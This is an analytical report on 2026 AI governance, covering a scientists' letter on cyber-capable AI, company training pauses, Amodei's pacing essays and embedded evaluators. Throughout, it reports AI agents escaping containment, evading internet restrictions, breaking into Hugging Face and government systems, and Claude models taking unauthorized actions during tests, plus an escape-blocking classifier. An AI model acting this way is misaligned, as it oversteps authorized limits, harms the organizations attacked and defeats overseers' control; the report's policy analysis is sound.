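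Trump's agreement with China is closer to what the employees wanted, because it is international. After he met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the escaped agents gave both governments a practical reason for a channel. The agreement to talk falls far short of the binding limits that the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to negotiate by the end of 2026.

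### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The scientists published their open letter on AI and cybersecurity on 13 October, two weeks after the White House accord. David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted it after talking to people in both fields (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, signed alongside Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Early reports gave more than 200 signatories, and dpa-AFX reported 463. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) reported 499 by 19 October.

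The signatories made three recommendations. Organizations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default" to cutting those models off from the internet. Governments and experts should help create an international body that sets standards for alignment and for safely giving models more outside access. Developers would have to report to that body every security incident in which containment fails, and the body would keep a record and eventually make it public.

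According to InfoCom, they also wanted developers to limit what a model that stays connected may do, because it is hard to predict whether its behaviour will cause a security failure, for example if its goals differ from what its makers intended. This is the same basic worry as in the older warnings about losing control, but security engineers can already observe this danger.

According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signatories want independent oversight of isolated models and think companies' voluntary promises are not enough. Yet none of the three recommendations explicitly gives the international body the power to inspect a laboratory or stop a test. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) notes that the letter leaves open who would lead the body, who would pay for it and how anyone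 would make companies report to it. A company that hid an incident would therefore risk little unless governments required reporting by law.

Isolation is also easier to require for tests than for products, because customers cannot use an isolated model online. The recommendation could apply to most frontier models, since a model that is good at writing software is usually good at finding flaws in it. The signatories partly address this by making isolation the default until the new body has agreed on safer kinds of access. Companies would still have to decide what to do with connected models they already sell.

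Part of the third recommendation is already law. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the Commission, and California's SB 53 requires reports of some incidents to the state. The recommended worldwide register, which the public could eventually read, would be new.

Yann LeCun did not sign. According to Infobae, he argued that the recent incidents came from engineering failures, not an existential risk. But the signatories themselves blamed some of the incidents on poor cybersecurity, and isolation and incident reports are sensible remedies for engineering failures. Someone could accept his account of the incidents and still support all three recommendations. His objection is a stronger argument against people who cite the break-ins as evidence that AI will soon kill everyone.

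The European Commission came closest to replying in October, when Virkkunen described incidents in which developers could not control their own services as very serious. She said the Commission had sent about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, safety questions and guidance on how outsiders should evaluate them (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). This goes some way towards independent testing, but the Commission was enforcing the AI Act rather than responding to the scientists, as Regnier had already mentioned the first requests for information in September.

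Canada has proposed something much closer to the international body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a "technology stability board" that would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models and include a way to report incidents, according to BetaKit. But he said in September that he had discussed the board with other G7 ministers (Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*), so the idea cannot have come from the October letter.

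The letter could still affect the details. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, both signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, a member of Prime Minister Mark Carney's new advisory council on AI. They can also advise the government privately, so the letter's own influence would be hard to isolate. If the G7 does create a board, the best evidence of the letter's influence would be a feature that Solomon had not already proposed, such as a public register of containment failures.

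## Whether AI companies slowed down

AI companies could have slowed down without government action, but no leading developer announced a slowdown after the pause letter. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training, mostly because their own AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

### The six months after the pause letter

A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended on 22 September 2023. On 10 May, Google's chief executive said the company was training a new model, Gemini. Outside researchers later estimated that Gemini's largest version took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4. At least one laboratory was therefore probably doing what the letter asked it not to do.

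Other new systems were no more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause proposed in the letter did not cover them. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later. But TechCrunch had reported in April that Anthropic, while raising money, told investors it would spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

OpenAI came closest to complying. Sam Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and in May he told the Senate that it had no plans to start within six months. In November he told the Financial Times that work on GPT-5 had begun. Altman did not attribute the delay to the letter, and OpenAI might have waited anyway, since GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3.

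On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre concluded that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. He thought they had shown that they cared most about speed and competitive advantage, so lawmakers would have to impose safety.

The extinction statement included no requests to companies, but five weeks after Altman signed it, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. The Superintelligence Statement had even less visible effect. Six days after its release, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to automate the work of an AI researcher by March 2028, and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team the following week.

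### Promises with conditions

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised outside security testing before release, better protection of their models against theft, and ways to mark AI-generated material. The pause letter had also asked for audits and watermarks, but the commitments did not require anyone to stop training. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises, and the average score was about half of the maximum.

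Companies then began to say when they would stop developing a model. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, with a rule against developing a model further if its risk remained "critical" despite safeguards. In May 2024, sixteen companies meeting in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

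In these promises, the companies accept that they might need to pause, but each decides for itself whether the conditions for a pause have been met. Competition also weakened the promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

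Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have mattered most when rivals were close behind, but the new policy lets the company continue in that situation. It may still pause when it is well ahead and has less to lose.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Reason given |
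|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Claude models had broken into real systems during tests |
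| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of it | The same |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date found | Agents had evaded internet restrictions and entered government websites |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do |

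Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was also moving resources into safety. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of such a model, so the company had to follow an existing rule as well as deal with an incident.

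Anthropic took longer to announce a pause. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had earlier said it would not need one if its safety guardrails worked as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the unauthorized actions on poor operational security and on the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. Some of the riskiest training was still on hold at the end of August, according to iXBT's *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

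Both companies stopped the activities that had gone wrong and restarted most of them within weeks, after adding new safeguards. These pauses were closer to Asilomar, where biologists put off particular experiments, than to the pause letter, which would have stopped all training above a certain size.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. In November OpenAI said it had accepted "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Outsiders would find it hard to judge how much the pause hurt OpenAI competitively, because stopping some training could also have freed chips for paying users. Two weeks before the pause, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

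Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was unclear at the start of December whether that pause had ended. But OpenAI had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, in November, so it is very unlikely to have stopped all work on its strongest models until December.

### Whether the Pacing statement helped

A company that pauses alone may worry that customers and investors will think it is in trouble. The Pacing statement could have eased that worry, because more than a thousand employees and several executives had just said that the industry might need to slow down. OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of an announcement it made in August, three weeks after the statement.

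The timing counts against a larger role for the statement. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios places this remark before his podcast interview, which came out on the same day as the statement, so some training had apparently stopped by then. OpenAI had also helped word the statement, and may have added its own vocabulary to the text rather than borrowed from it. Anthropic had held back a model before any of this. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

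The incidents explain the decision to pause better than the statement does. Zvi described a similar change in his own views, saying that before the Hugging Face attack he would have called it premature to force laboratories to slow down.

The statement could still have affected what the companies told the public. Good evidence of this would be drafts or messages in which managers cited it as a reason to announce a pause, or records of similar pauses before July that the companies kept quiet. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Meta, which had far fewer signatories, would be less helpful unless Meta had comparable incidents and something to announce.

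### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from 12 September, drew more clearly on the statement. Amodei took his title phrase from the statement, which he had signed in July, and linked to its website. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

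He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

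Anthropic committed itself only to letting in evaluators. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He also rejected the 2023 call for a pause, which he thought "made little sense back then" because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to doubt that six months of safety research in 2023 would have achieved much. But the pause letter also called for auditors, regulators and shared safety protocols, which take years to set up and would have been useful in 2026.

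Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. A day earlier, Siddiqui had reported that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis among the supporters.

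Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Others objected to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not think the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called the executives' informal agreement a cartel.

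### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have made the most progress on evaluators, and the White House accord included a similar promise. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Anthropic also agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

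OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations on 16 November. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. One team will stay for four months and another for six weeks. The teams cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was a main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat.

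Evaluators with the same access as employees could tell outsiders whether a pause had happened. But even with full access, they could not always predict what a system will do in the real world. Evaluators told NPR that tests often fail to do so (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Anthropic's delay and its speed

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law to limit the speed of AI progress. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than the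 summer's pauses. He said the delay had helped Anthropic fix more than 18,000 security problems, and that he would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, pointed out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check the new one. It also found the delay mentioned in Anthropic's October filing for its share sale, and conceded that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so there was probably some delay. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

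Anthropic's faster pace could more than make up for the delay. METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. A complete six-week halt would leave 46 weeks in the year. At double speed, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 92 weeks. Even at 1.3 times, it would make about 60 weeks' worth, more than a full year's progress at the old speed. These figures are uncertain because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

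Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

The wait may delay research by much less than 14 days, because Anthropic can keep using its older models. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, 14 days of work would take about 11.7 days with it, so the delay would be about 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed, the delay would be a week. Häggström imagined six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six such waits would add two to six weeks in total.

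Companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November. Zvi's *AI #196* describes new models from OpenAI and Google that month. But by the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of newer frontier models and postponed full internal use of one.

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each new threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has started publishing its own figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,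 admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason at length, Webtekno reports. The proposal has no numerical limit, no timetable and nobody to enforce it.
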